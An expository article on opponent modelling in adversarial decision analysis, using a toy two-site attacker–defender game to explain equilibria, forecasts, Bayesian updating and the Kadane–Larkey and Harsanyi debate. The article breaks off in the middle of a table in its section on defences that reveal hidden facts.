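# Opponent modelling in adversarial decision analysis: turning a two-player game into one player's decision problem

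## The contest between an attacker and a defender, and the ideas needed to analyse it

In decision analysis, opponent modelling means describing how another player in a contest chooses, in enough detail to assign probabilities to what they will do. A player who has these probabilities can treat the contest like any other choice under uncertainty, by working out how good each action would be on average and taking the best one. Adversarial decision analysis is the part of the field that deals with players whose interests clash, such as rival bidders at an auction, or a hacker and the people who run the network.

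An opponent is harder to forecast than the weather because the opponent is making forecasts too. The best place to attack and the best place to defend each depend on what the other side does. An attacker who expects a guard at the most valuable target does better to attack elsewhere. But if the defender expects this and moves the guard, the most valuable target is left open, and the attacker does better to attack it after all. This reasoning is circular and has no obvious stopping point.

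Game theory is the mathematical study of choices that depend on one another. Its standard way to resolve the circular reasoning this creates is to look for an equilibrium. Another way is to forecast what the opponent will do. Both use the same few terms, which can all be defined with one very small game.

### The two-site game

An attacker (he) can strike one of two sites, and a defender (she) can guard one of them. If he strikes the unguarded site, he gains 3 if it is site 1 and 1 if it is site 2. He gains nothing from striking the guarded site. She loses whatever he gains. The table gives his gain in each case.

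| | She guards site 1 | She guards site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| He attacks site 1 | 0 | 3 |
| He attacks site 2 | 1 | 0 |

The game comes from J. D. Williams's primer *The Compleat Strategyst* (1954), where the two sites are military installations. A player's options are called actions, and each player here has two. The players choose simultaneously, which means that neither knows the other's choice when making his or her own (*Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2015). The defender may have posted her guard a week earlier, but the game is the same as long as the attacker cannot find out where.

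The numbers in the table are utilities, which measure how much a player likes each outcome, for whatever reason. The scale has a fairly exact meaning. Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, describe utilities as mimicking a player's willingness to bet at given odds. If success at site 1 is worth 3 to the attacker, success at site 2 is worth 1 and failure is worth 0, he would be equally happy with a sure success at site 2 and a one-in-three chance of success at site 1. Only such comparisons matter, so multiplying all of a player's utilities by the same positive number, or adding a constant to them, changes none of his preferences, just as converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not change which of two days is warmer. Williams, for instance, counts what survives for the defender out of a total of 4, so a loss of 3 in the table above is a 1 in his version, and the players should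 act in the same way.

The outcome often stays uncertain even after both players have acted, because a lock may hold or a bomb may fail to go off. Each entry in the table is therefore an expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If an attack on an unguarded site 1 worked half the time, with success worth 6 and failure worth 0, the entry would be 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3. Money can't always take the place of utility. Williams compares two gambles that both average zero, one with stakes of 1 and the other with stakes of 1,000. A player whom the larger loss would ruin has good reason to prefer the smaller gamble, so the sums of money should be replaced by numbers that reflect what each result is worth to that player.

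The defender loses exactly what the attacker gains, so their utilities add up to zero in every cell. This makes the game zero-sum, which is a strong assumption. Williams thinks it unlikely to hold once each side's payoffs reflect its real values, since there is no reason why the defender should mind a loss exactly as much as the attacker enjoys it. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) therefore give the two players separate utilities in their general version of the game, and separate opinions about how likely an attack is to succeed. The two-site game keeps the zero-sum form so that one table can serve for both players.

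A best response is an act with the highest expected utility against a given choice, or mix of choices, by the other player. If she guards site 1, his best response is to attack site 2, which brings him 1 instead of 0. If she guards site 2, his best response is to attack site 1, which brings him 3. Her best response is to guard the site that he attacks.

An action is dominated if some other action does better whatever the opponent does. Neither player has a dominated action here. The attacker would have one if he could also make a feint with a payoff of −0.5, because a real attack on either site never brings him less than 0. If he could make a half-hearted attack on site 2, it might gain him 0.5 when the defender is elsewhere and 0 when she is there. The full attack on site 2 would then never be worse and would sometimes be better, so it would weakly dominate the half-hearted one.

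Banks and colleagues state that a player who maximises expected utility never chooses a dominated action, as long as the player puts some probability on every action of the opponent. The half-hearted attack shows why this condition is needed. If the attacker is certain that the defender is guarding site 2, the full and half-hearted attacks on it are both worth 0, so he has no reason to prefer the full one. If he has any doubt, the full attack has the higher expected utility.

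### The equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. No pair of definite choices in the two-site game is an equilibrium, which is why the reasoning at the start of the section went in a circle. In two of the table's four cells, the attacker has run into the guard and would rather have gone to the other site. In the other two, the defender has guarded the wrong site and would rather have guarded the one attacked.

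The outcome is still undetermined if each player prepares for the worst. Whichever site the attacker commits to, his worst outcome is a gain of 0. The defender's worst outcome is a loss of 1 if she commits to site 1 and a loss of 3 if she commits to site 2, so she can limit her loss to 1 by choosing site 1. Where the result falls between 0 and 1 depends on which player better predicts the other's choice.

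A player who uses a mixed strategy picks an action at random, with probabilities fixed in advance, so even a shrewd opponent cannot predict which action will come up. John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies.

To find it here, let *q* be the probability that she guards site 1. His two actions then have these expected utilities:

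- attack site 1: *q* × 0 + (1 − *q*) × 3 = 3(1 − *q*)
- attack site 2: *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 0 = *q*

If one of these is larger, he will take that action, she will want to guard against it, and he will then want to switch. He is willing to mix only if the two are equal. Setting 3(1 − *q*) = *q* gives *q* = 3/4.

The same argument from her side gives his probabilities. Let *p* be the probability that he attacks site 1. If she guards site 1, she loses 1 whenever he attacks site 2, an average loss of 1 − *p*. If she guards site 2, she loses 3 whenever he attacks site 1, an average loss of 3*p*. The two averages are equal when *p* = 1/4.

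So in equilibrium she guards site 1 three times in four, and he attacks it one time in four. His average gain is 0.75, which game theorists call the value of the game. His mix guarantees him that average whatever she does. If she guards site 1 he gains 3/4 × 1 = 0.75, and if she guards site 2 he gains 1/4 × 3 = 0.75. Her mix likewise keeps his average at 0.75 whatever he does. He could publish his probabilities without losing anything. As Williams points out, a player needs to keep secret only which action chance has picked this time.

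The attacker should go mostly for the less valuable site because the defender is mostly at the other one. Attackers should not always favour the weaker target, though. Williams presents a similar-looking game alongside this one, in which a defender decides which of two bombers will carry the bomb and an enemy fighter decides which to attack. There the fighter should mostly attack the better-protected bomber, which usually carries the bomb.

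Each player's probabilities come from the *other* player's utilities, which Turocy and von Stengel call the least intuitive aspect of a mixed equilibrium. Suppose that site 1 becomes worth 9 to the attacker while the defender's loss there stays at 3, so the game is no longer zero-sum. He still attacks site 1 with probability *p* = 1/4, even though he values it more, because *p* must leave her indifferent and her losses have not changed. Her probability of guarding it rises to *q* = 0.9, the solution of 9(1 − *q*) = *q*.

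She can make that adjustment only if she knows that he now values the site at 9. The relevant idea is common knowledge, which two players have of a fact when both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates how much this adds to shared knowledge. Every student in a class may know that the teacher will be late, each thinking that nobody else does. When one of them says it aloud, the fact becomes common knowledge, although no student has learned anything new about the teacher.

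Game theorists usually assume that the payoff table is common knowledge. The attacker's guarantee of 0.75 does not depend on that assumption, since it follows from his own gains alone. The assumption matters for the prediction that the defender will *in fact* guard site 1 three times in four, because the usual argument for it requires each player to work out the other's problem. Banks and colleagues consider such common knowledge often unrealistic, which is one reason to want a forecast instead.

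### Choosing against a forecast

Suppose, then, that the attacker thinks the defender guards site 1 with probability 0.6. Perhaps he believes that she underrates what the site is worth to him, or that she has never thought about the problem in these terms. Williams calls game theory conservative because it does not assume that the enemy has "various degrees of ignorance or stupidity", and adds that anyone willing to assume this could devise many other criteria for choosing. The attacker makes a modest assumption of this kind when he uses 0.6.

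The supported player is the one whose decision the analyst is helping with and whose values and beliefs the analyst knows. Here that is the attacker. An opponent model is any description of how the other player chooses that yields probabilities for her actions. Those probabilities make up the forecast distribution, π. In this case π(guards site 1) = 0.6 and π(guards site 2) = 0.4.

With π in hand, only one player still has a choice to make, and Turocy and von Stengel note that the usual name for a game with one player is a decision problem. For each attack he multiplies the gain in each column of the table by the probability of that column, and adds up:

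- attack site 1: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.2
- attack site 2: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

He should attack site 1. By his own forecast this is worth 0.45 more than the equilibrium mix, which would bring him 0.75 here as it does everywhere else. Other forecasts give other answers:

| His probability that she guards site 1 | Value of attacking site 1 | Value of attacking site 2 | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
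| 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 | site 1 |
| 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.60 | site 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | either |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 | site 2 |

The attacker's best choice changes when the probability that she guards site 1 passes 0.75. This is also her equilibrium probability, because that is the one that makes both sites equally good for him. He therefore only needs to know which side of 0.75 the probability is on; the best attack is the same at 0.5 as at 0.6. If he gets the side wrong, he can average less than the 0.75 he could have guaranteed. For example, if she guards site 1 nine times in ten, attacking it brings him an average of only 0.3.

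The attacker also no longer needs to randomise. A mix of the two attacks is worth a weighted average of their separate values, so it can never beat the better of the two. At a forecast of 0.6, tossing a coin between the sites would bring him 0.9, which is worse than attacking site 1. In equilibrium he mixes to keep the defender from predicting him, but once π is fixed, her choice no longer responds to what he does.

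The 0.6 can be read in two ways. The defender may be using a random device that sends the guard to site 1 six times in ten. Or she may have already chosen a site, and the 0.6 measures only how sure the attacker is that it is site 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on game theory notes a similar dispute over mixed strategies, which some theorists interpret as real randomising and others as the opponent's uncertainty. The attacker's decision is the same under either reading, since the arithmetic does not depend on where the probability comes from.

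On the second reading, however, he may learn something before he acts. Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. It multiplies the probability of each possibility by the probability of seeing the evidence if that possibility were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose he sees lights on at site 1 at night, and thinks there is a 0.8 chance of lights if the guard is there and a 0.2 chance if she is not. The two products are 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so his new probability that she guards site 1 is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.08), or about 0.86. This is above the threshold, so he should now attack site 2.

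Analysts often draw these problems as influence diagrams. In the version that Banks and colleagues use, squares represent decisions, circles represent chance events and hexagons represent utilities. Arrows into a decision show what the player knows when making it, and arrows into other nodes show what affects them. In the attacker's diagram of the two-site game, his choice of site is a square, and the defender's choice of guard is a circle because he does not control it. Arrows run from both to a hexagon for his gain.

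## Treating the opponent's choice as an uncertain event

The attacker's calculation in the two-site game works in any contest with finitely many actions. Write *a* for an action of the attacker and *d* for an action of the defender. Let $u_A(d,a)$ be his utility when she does *d* and he does *a*, and let $\pi_A(d)$ be his probability that she does *d*. He should choose

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{d} u_A(d,a)\,\pi_A(d)$$

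The sum is the expected utility of *a*, and "arg max" picks out the action that makes it largest. The subscripts mark the utilities and probabilities as his. If the defender is the supported player, the roles change places:

$$d^* = \arg\max_{d} \sum_{a} u_D(d,a)\,\pi_D(a)$$

Her forecast is about him and his is about her, and nothing requires the two to fit together.

Banks and colleagues use a more general version, in which the result *s* of the contest stays uncertain after both players have acted. The attacker then also needs $p_A(s \mid d,a)$, his probability for each result given what the two of them did:

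$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{d} \Big[\sum_{s} u_A(a,s)\,p_A(s \mid d,a)\Big]\,\pi_A(d)$$

The bracket is an entry in the payoff table, calculated from its parts. Suppose guards are imperfect, so that an attack succeeds with probability 0.9 at an unguarded site and 0.2 at a guarded one. Success is still worth 3 at site 1 and 1 at site 2. If the attacker thinks she guards site 1 with probability 0.6, attacking it is worth 3 × (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 1.44, and attacking site 2 is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. The probability of her guarding site 1 above which he should attack site 2 rises from 0.75 to about 0.89. He would therefore still attack site 1 after seeing the lights there, which raised his probability to 0.86 and sent him to site 2 when guards were perfect.

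An influence diagram of the game has a square for each player's decision and a hexagon for each player's utilities. To turn the game into one player's decision problem, we replace his opponent's square with a circle, which represents her choice as an uncertain event, and remove her hexagon. He then considers her utilities only as evidence about what she will do.

### What follows from the formula alone

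A mix of actions never does better than the best action in it, so at least one definite action is always optimal under the formula. Equilibrium can require mixing because both players must choose best responses at once, and no pair of definite choices in the two-site game achieves this. In the reduction, only the supported player has to choose a best response, so mixing is never necessary.

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn (1982) goes further in *How to Make Sense of Game Theory*. He points out that even an attacker who expects an equilibrium has no reason of his own to randomise, since both attacks are then worth the same to him. Spohn also rejects the usual appeal to secrecy for a game played once, because by assumption the defender cannot learn the attacker's choice before making her own. He accepts that randomising early in a long series can make a player harder to predict later. His rejection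 of the secrecy argument for a single game seems a little hasty, because a defender who can reconstruct the attacker's forecast can predict his definite act without seeing it, which is a real drawback of relying on a definite act.

The result about dominated actions that Banks and colleagues state, which requires every opposing action to have positive probability, has a short proof. Suppose that action *b* weakly dominates action *a*, and let *d′* be an action of hers against which *b* is strictly better. The expected utility of *b* minus that of *a* is

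$$\sum_{d} \pi_A(d)\,\big[u_A(d,b) - u_A(d,a)\big]$$

No term in this sum is negative, and the term for *d′* is positive because $\pi_A(d') > 0$. So *b* has the higher expected utility, and *a* cannot be the recommended action. The proof also covers an action dominated by a *mix* of others, because if the mix has a higher expected utility than *a*, at least one action in the mix does too.

This is a fairly weak guarantee. The converse also holds in finite games, where any action that no other action or mix of actions dominates is a best response to some forecast that gives every opponent choice a positive probability. An attacker who could pick any forecast could therefore justify any undominated action. In the two-site game that means either attack, so nearly all the guidance has to come from π.

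### Kadane and Larkey's argument

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book founded game theory, wanted to use probability to measure utility. They thought subjective probability would not serve that purpose and insisted on long-run frequency. But a defender's choice on one particular night has no long-run frequency. By 1982 there was a well-developed alternative, due mainly to the statistician Leonard Savage, in which probabilities express one person's degrees of belief and are reflected in that person's preferences among gambles.

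Joseph Kadane and P. D. Larkey applied this alternative to games in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982). The paper, which Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999) later reprinted, opens with von Neumann and Morgenstern's remark about frequencies. The philosopher Isaac Levi sums up its argument in *Prediction, bayesian deliberation and correlated equilibrium* (1998), and it goes roughly like this:

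1. A rational player maximises expected utility, given his or her own probabilities.
2. What the other players will do is uncertain, so the player needs probabilities for their moves.
3. How the others choose is an empirical question. It includes whether they maximise expected utility, what they want, what they believe, and whether they take the player to be rational.
4. The theory of rational choice has no rule for answering that question. Players should use whatever evidence they have about how the others behave.

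It follows that a rational player need not follow any solution concept. A solution concept is a rule, such as Nash equilibrium, for working out from a game's description how rational players will play it. Kadane and Larkey observed that players could satisfy every requirement in the list without reaching a Nash equilibrium or any other such solution.

This happens easily in the two-site game. Suppose the attacker thinks the defender guards site 1 with probability 0.6, and she thinks he attacks site 1 with probability 0.5. He attacks site 1 and finds it guarded, because she expects an average loss of 0.5 from guarding site 1 and 1.5 from guarding site 2. He was unlucky, or badly informed, but both chose rationally given what they believed.

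Kadane and Larkey also concluded that some of game theory's standard distinctions matter much less than they seem to, including those between two-person and many-person games and between zero-sum and other games. The zero-sum distinction matters less because the formula includes the attacker's utilities but not the defender's, so he can apply it without asking whether her losses equal his gains. Adding a third player only lengthens the list of things the others might jointly do. Kadane and Larkey thought the difference between playing once and playing repeatedly becomes more important, which makes sense because in repeated play the attacker and defender can learn about each other.

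The attacker needs normative theory, which is about what a player should do, for himself, and positive theory, which is about what players actually do, for his opponent. Howard Raiffa, one of the founders of decision analysis, made this asymmetry explicit in *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982), where the analyst prescribes for one party and describes the other. He was already close to the idea in his 1957 textbook with Luce. A passage from it, quoted in *Assessing strategic risk* (Aumann and Dreze, 2005), suggests using both the structure of the game and psychological information about the adversary to form a probability distribution over the adversary's strategies, and then choosing the best act against it.

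Because of this asymmetry, one of the better arguments for equilibrium doesn't apply. That argument concerns a theory that tells every player what to do and that all of them can read. If the theory recommended anything other than an equilibrium, at least one player would see a reason to depart from the recommendation. Private advice to one player doesn't face this problem. Spohn adds that even for a public theory, the argument proves less than its users think. It shows that if the theory singles out one choice as rational for each player, those choices must form an equilibrium, but not that the theory can single out one choice at all.

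### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi had already considered and rejected this approach. In a 1965 paper that Spohn quotes, he agreed that a player whose expectations were given would face an ordinary maximisation problem. But he thought game theory could not take expectations as given, since one of its main tasks was to work out what intelligent players can rationally expect of one another. A year later he claimed that the payoffs determine these expectations.

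Harsanyi (1982), commenting on Kadane and Larkey's paper, put the objection more bluntly. Solution concepts describe rational action when all the players expect each other to act rationally. Rejecting these concepts, he wrote, "amounts to throwing away an important piece of information", namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be. He added that even when players are not completely rational, game theory can help them form reasonable expectations.

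Kadane and Larkey replied in the same issue of *Management Science*, Harsanyi wrote a rejoinder, and a longer answer followed in *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts* (1983). That paper argues that researchers often confuse normative statements with positive ones, and that poor testing of models lets the confusion persist. A Bayesian who admits that information is incomplete and that theories of behaviour are imperfect can avoid this confusion. On this view, "the defender is rational" is a claim about a particular person, and the attacker needs evidence for it.

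But suppose he has the evidence. How much does it tell him?

The attacker can sometimes learn a good deal about the defender's choice by assuming she is rational. Suppose she could also leave her guard at home, losing 3 to an attack on site 1 and 1 to an attack on site 2. Whatever she expects him to do, she would do better to post the guard at one site or the other. If he believes she is rational but gives this option a probability of 0.3, he is ignoring information. He should set the probability to zero, or very close to zero if he wants to keep the guarantee against dominated actions.

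In the original two-site game, assuming that the defender is rational doesn't help the attacker predict her choice. She guards site 1 if she thinks he will attack it with a probability above 1/4, and site 2 if she thinks the probability is lower. She can hold either belief even if she is certain that he is rational. She may expect him at site 1 because she thinks he expects the guard at site 2, and she may think he expects that because he believes she expects him at site 2, and so on in a cycle. The attacker can therefore assume rationality at every level of this reasoning and still assign any probability between 0 and 1 to her guarding site 1. Spohn makes the same point with a larger game, in which mutual knowledge of rationality eliminates no actions, however many levels it extends to. In another of his examples, five rounds of such reasoning leave each player with only one action, but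 he regards games like that as special cases.

Players' knowledge of each other's *forecasts* does force an equilibrium. Spohn proves this for two-player games in general, and the two-site game illustrates why. Suppose both players are rational and each knows the other's utilities, rationality and forecast. Let *q* be the attacker's probability that the defender guards site 1.

- If *q* is below 3/4, he attacks site 1. She knows his forecast, so she is certain of this and guards site 1. He knows that she is certain, so *q* must be 1, which is a contradiction.
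- If *q* is above 3/4, he attacks site 2. She is certain of this and guards site 2, so *q* must be 0, which is again a contradiction.

Only *q* = 3/4 is left, and the same reasoning from her side gives a probability of 1/4 that he attacks site 1. These are the equilibrium probabilities, but here they are the players' beliefs, and neither player has to randomise.

It is hard to see how the players would come to know each other's forecasts. Spohn finds a circularity in the natural suggestion that each knows roughly what evidence the other has and that the two think alike. The shared evidence was supposed to explain why each can guess the other's forecast, but once each can guess it, the equilibrium forecast follows regardless of what the evidence was. Spohn is equally unconvinced by a procedure that Harsanyi developed in the 1970s, which takes the players' prior forecasts and moves them mathematically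 towards an equilibrium. He asks why an attacker who has a well-informed forecast and has learned nothing new should revise it.

Harsanyi therefore seems right that a forecast should reflect whatever the attacker knows about the opponent's reasoning, but he seems to have overstated how much that evidence can establish. Kadane and Larkey, who wanted players to use all their empirical information, did not dispute the first point. Harsanyi's weaker suggestion, that equilibrium can help in forming expectations, is also compatible with the reduction, since the equilibrium value of 3/4 may be a sensible starting point when the attacker knows little about the opponent. Roger Myerson raises a different objection, that a player forming the forecast has to think about the opponent's beliefs about the player's own beliefs, with no obvious place to stop.

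*Management Science* published three further notes on the exchange in 1983. *On Choosing Between Rev. Bayes and Prof. Von Neumann* describes the two approaches as "virtually first cousins", but with differences that matter to managers who model their decisions as games. Alvin Roth and Françoise Schoumaker, in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games: Some Further Comments*, brought in experimental and other empirical results, which are relevant if the opponent's behaviour is an empirical matter. Michael Rothkopf's note, *Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior*, is the most constructive of the three. He proposed models, intended especially for auctions, in which competitors respond partly to a rational analysis and partly to other things, and he described two of them. A bidder could use such a model to forecast rivals' behaviour without deciding whether they are fully rational.

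### Is an opponent like the weather?

Spohn regards other people as parts of the outside world, which in daily life often enter our decisions just as traffic or weather conditions do. Reducing the game to one player's decision problem works only if the attacker can assign probabilities to his opponent's acts and use them as he would use probabilities of rain.

One way to test this is to ask how such probabilities would be measured, which is normally done with bets. If a farmer is indifferent between getting a dollar if it rains and getting a dollar with an objective chance of 0.3, the farmer's probability of rain is 0.3. The bet has no effect on the rain. Aumann and Dreze argue that a bet on an opponent's act is different, because it gives the player a new interest in what the opponent does. That may change how the player acts, and so how the opponent should respond.

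They illustrate this with a coordination game. Each player gets 7 if they coordinate on one pair of choices, 1 if they coordinate on another, and nothing otherwise. One would expect them to choose the pair worth 7. But if each player also has a side bet that pays 8 when the other makes the choice belonging to the worse pair, coordinating on that pair is worth 9 to each of them, and the original prediction is no longer compelling. Keeping the bet secret doesn't help much in theory, since the opponent may suspect that it exists, and it makes no sense for a theory to assume that the opponent *knows* there is no bet when there is one.

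The difficulty doesn't arise in the two-site game. Attacking site 2 pays the attacker 1 if she guards site 1 and 0 if she doesn't, so it is already a bet on where she puts the guard. He can compare it with an outright lottery for the same prize without adding anything to the game. Few games contain such a bet, and Aumann and Dreze's general solution uses only strategies that the player really has. They consider lotteries whose prizes are either outcomes of the game or the chance to play it with a specified strategy. They assume that the player's preferences among these lotteries obey the usual axioms of utility theory, and that the player prefers a lottery that does better whatever the opponent does. From this they prove that the player must act as if maximising expected utility with some set of probabilities for the opponent's acts. The probabilities may not be unique, but all sets that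 fit the preferences give the same expected utility for any given lottery.

So the reduction keeps its foundation, although Aumann and Dreze admit a gap. Theorists in Savage's tradition like to define a preference by what a person would choose if offered just two options. But offering a player just two strategies changes the game, and Aumann and Dreze have no fully satisfactory way around this. Kadane, Levi and colleagues, however, maintain in *Elicitation for games* (2011) that finding a player's probabilities for an opponent's moves is exactly like finding them for any other uncertain event. In practice they are probably close to right. The side bets in the coordination game are larger than any payoff in it, whereas an analyst who privately asks the attacker about small hypothetical stakes is unlikely to cause the defender to move her guard.

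In *Is Bayesian Rationality Compatible with Strategic Rationality?*, Mariotti (1995) had gone further and called for a "divorce" between game theory and individual decision theory. He showed that two of Savage's less controversial axioms, ordering and dominance, conflict with some elementary principles of game theory. He attributed the conflict to the framework itself, in which a person chooses among acts whose results depend on the state of the world.

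Games strain this framework. Suppose the attacker thinks that the defender guards site 1 with probability 0.9, so he prefers attacking site 2. He then acquires a heavy weapon that works only at site 2, and she hears about it. He now expects her to move the guard, and his probability that she is at site 1 falls to 0.4. An ordinary attack is now worth 1.8 to him at site 1 and only 0.4 at site 2, so adding a third option has reversed his ranking of the other two. This reversal would look inconsistent in a choice that depended only on the weather, but it is sensible here because she responds to what he is able to do.

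Savage's theory requires a person to rank every conceivable act, including acts the game doesn't offer, using one fixed set of probabilities. In a game, those probabilities may hold for only one list of options. Aumann and Dreze credit Mariotti with seeing that a player should rank only the strategies available in the game at hand, and they prove that expected utility still applies under this restriction. Kadane and colleagues take standard Bayesian theory as their standard of rationality and would add further principles to it only reluctantly, so they have reason to doubt any principle of game theory that conflicts with it. On both views, the attacker can keep using the formula if he makes a new forecast whenever the game changes.

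Rain also differs from the attacker's own choice, because he makes that choice rather than waiting to learn it. Spohn and Levi both hold that a person who is deciding what to do should not assign probabilities to the options. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues from bets. Suppose the attacker prefers to attack site 1, and someone offers him a bet that wins a prize if he does. He should be willing to pay up to the full value of the prize for the bet, because he can make sure of winning. If his betting rate measures his belief, he is already certain that he will attack site 1. But then site 2 is no longer a serious possibility for him, and he has nothing left to decide. Spohn's simpler reason is that such probabilities are of no use in making the choice.

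Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, objects that being willing to take the bet together with the attack is not the same as being willing to take the bet on its own. Levi answers that someone who considers the bet on its own is no longer deliberating about the attack. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects many of the main arguments for the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction, and suggests several uses for probabilities of one's own acts.

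The reduction does not depend on how this dispute is settled, because the formula does not use the attacker's probabilities for his own acts. The dispute does matter for some arguments for equilibrium, such as Robert Aumann's 1987 argument that rational players will reach a correlated equilibrium, a generalisation of Nash equilibrium in which the players' choices may depend on related signals. Aumann assumes that the players share a common prior over everybody's acts, including their own, and Levi thinks that no deliberating player can have such a prior.

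The formula assumes that her act is independent of his, so it uses a single forecast π(*d*) for all of his options, just as a farmer uses the same forecast of rain whether or not he has brought in the hay. Suppose that a lookout may notice the attacker's preparations, so that she guards site 1 with probability 0.9 if he goes there and 0.4 if he goes to site 2. He then needs a separate forecast for each option, π(*d* | *a*). Attacking site 1 is worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and attacking site 2 is worth 0.4, so he should go to site 2. If he averaged the two forecasts to 0.65 and used that for both options, he would value an attack on site 1 at 1.05 and wrongly choose it. The average would also depend on how likely he thought he was to attack each site, which is the kind of probability that Spohn and Levi say he should do without. Kadane and colleagues identify this possible dependence between act and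 state as the only departure from the standard theory that matters for their treatment of games.

The case is harder when the defender has no lookout but reasons very much as the attacker does. If the attacker leans towards site 1, that is some evidence that she foresaw it, even though nothing he does can now move the guard. Newcomb's problem, in which someone chooses after a reliable predictor has already acted on a prediction of that choice, has the same structure. Causal decision theorists would have the attacker ignore this evidence and use the same forecast for both attacks, because his choice cannot affect where the guard is. Evidential decision theorists would have him use a different forecast for each attack. Levi argues that such cases are not proper decision problems, because setting them up requires probabilities for the chooser's own options.

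## What the attacker knows before choosing

In the two-site game, each player chooses without seeing the other's choice, as in a sealed-bid auction. In other contests, a player can observe the opponent first, as when a burglar watches a building for a week before breaking in. What a player sees before choosing determines what they still have to forecast.

The table gives three arrangements. In it, $p_D(a \mid d)$ is the defender's probability that the attacker does *a* if she does *d*, and *v* is a fact that she knows and he doesn't, such as a weakness in one of the sites.

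| What the attacker sees | What he must forecast | What she must forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Her defence, $\pi_A(d)$ | His attack, $\pi_D(a)$ |
| Her defence | Nothing about her | His attack after each defence, $p_D(a \mid d)$ |
| Her defence, but not *v* | The hidden fact, given her defence, $p_A(v \mid d)$ | His attack after each defence, $p_D(a \mid d)$ |

### Neither player sees the other's choice

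When the players move simultaneously, the attacker needs a forecast of the defender's choice, $\pi_A(d)$, which in the two-site game is a single number. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, use the example of a government deciding whether to put undercover marshals on flights that terrorists may try to hijack. Because the hijackers can't tell marshals from passengers, they have to forecast whether marshals are on board, which they wouldn't need to do if the marshals wore uniforms.

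With a probability of 0.6 that the defender guards site 1, the attacker expects 1.2 from attacking it. If he could see which site she guards before choosing, he would always attack the other one, and would expect 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8. A reliable look is therefore worth up to 0.6 to him, which decision analysts call the expected value of perfect information. But the calculation assumes that she still guards site 1 with probability 0.6, which is doubtful if she knows that he is looking.

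### The attacker sees the defence first

Suppose now that she posts the guard, he sees where, and he then attacks. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. His problem becomes

$$a^*(d) = \arg\max_a u_A(d,a)$$

and the forecast distribution has dropped out. He may still be unsure whether a lock will hold, but he needs no opinion about her values, her beliefs or even her sanity.

The defender now has the harder problem. She has to predict his reaction to each defence she might choose:

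$$d^* = \arg\max_d \sum_a u_D(d,a)\,p_D(a \mid d)$$

Like the attacker who feared a lookout, she needs a separate forecast for each of her options.

With perfect guards, she can predict that he will attack the unguarded site as long as it is worth anything to him, so she should guard site 1 and accept a loss of 1. She would lose only 0.75 on average with the equilibrium mix, so being watched increases her average loss by 0.25.

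The attacker gains 1 in this version, less than the 1.2 he expected when he couldn't see the guard and thought she might well leave site 1 open. Being able to look seemed to be worth 0.6 to him, but the guard no longer leaves site 1 open once she knows he can look. A player can always ignore information, so having it can hurt him only if his opponent knows he has it and changes her behaviour.

Her forecast is harder when guards are imperfect. As before, an attack succeeds with probability 0.9 at an unguarded site and 0.2 at a guarded one. She loses 3 if site 1 falls and 1 if site 2 falls. She knows he values success at site 2 at 1, but she isn't sure how much he values success at site 1. She gives probability 0.3 to a value of 2, 0.4 to a value of 3 and 0.3 to a value of 9.

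If she guards site 1, attacking it is worth 0.2 times his value for it, while attacking site 2 is worth 0.9. He therefore attacks the guarded site only if he values it above 4.5. This gives her $p_D(\text{site 1} \mid \text{guard 1}) = 0.3$. If she guards site 2 instead, he attacks site 1 at any of the three values. Her expected losses are:

- guard site 1: 0.3 × 0.2 × 3 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81
- guard site 2: 0.9 × 3 = 2.7

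She should guard site 1. Real problems need a more careful way of building $p_D(a \mid d)$, but it also starts by working out what he would do under each possibility.

The standard game-theoretic solution also works backwards, finding the attacker's best response to each defence and then the defender's best defence given those responses. Banks and colleagues point out that this requires less common knowledge than simultaneous play does. The defender must know the attacker's utilities and probabilities, but he doesn't need to know hers, because he sees her decision.

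Even an attacker who has seen the defence needs to forecast the defender's next choice if she will act again after the attack. Rios and Rios Insua describe contests in which the defender prepares, the attacker strikes, and the defender then tries to limit the damage. They cite a model of this kind for a ship owner facing pirates in the Gulf of Aden. The pirates can see how the ship is protected before they attack, but what an attack is worth to them also depends on how the owner will respond.

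### A visible defence can reveal a hidden fact

A defender often knows something that her opponent would like to know, such as which of two sites has the weaker walls. If her defence depends on what she knows, then the attacker can learn about the hidden fact from the defence. Bayes' rule gives

$$p_A(v \mid d) \propto p_A(v)\,p_A(d \mid v)$$

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and $p_A(d \mid v)$ is his probability that she would choose this defence if *v* were true.

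Suppose that site 2 may contain a secret store. A successful attack there is worth 30 to the attacker if there is a store and 1 if there isn't. Success at site 1 is still worth 3, guards are imperfect as before, and the defender again loses whatever he gains. He initially believes there is a store with probability 0.2. He thinks she would guard site 2 with probability 0.9 if there were one, and 0.1 if there weren't.

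He then sees the guard at site 2. The two products are 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the probability of a store rises to 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69. This reverses his choice:

| | Attack site 1 (unguarded) | Attack site 2 (guarded) |
|---|---|---|
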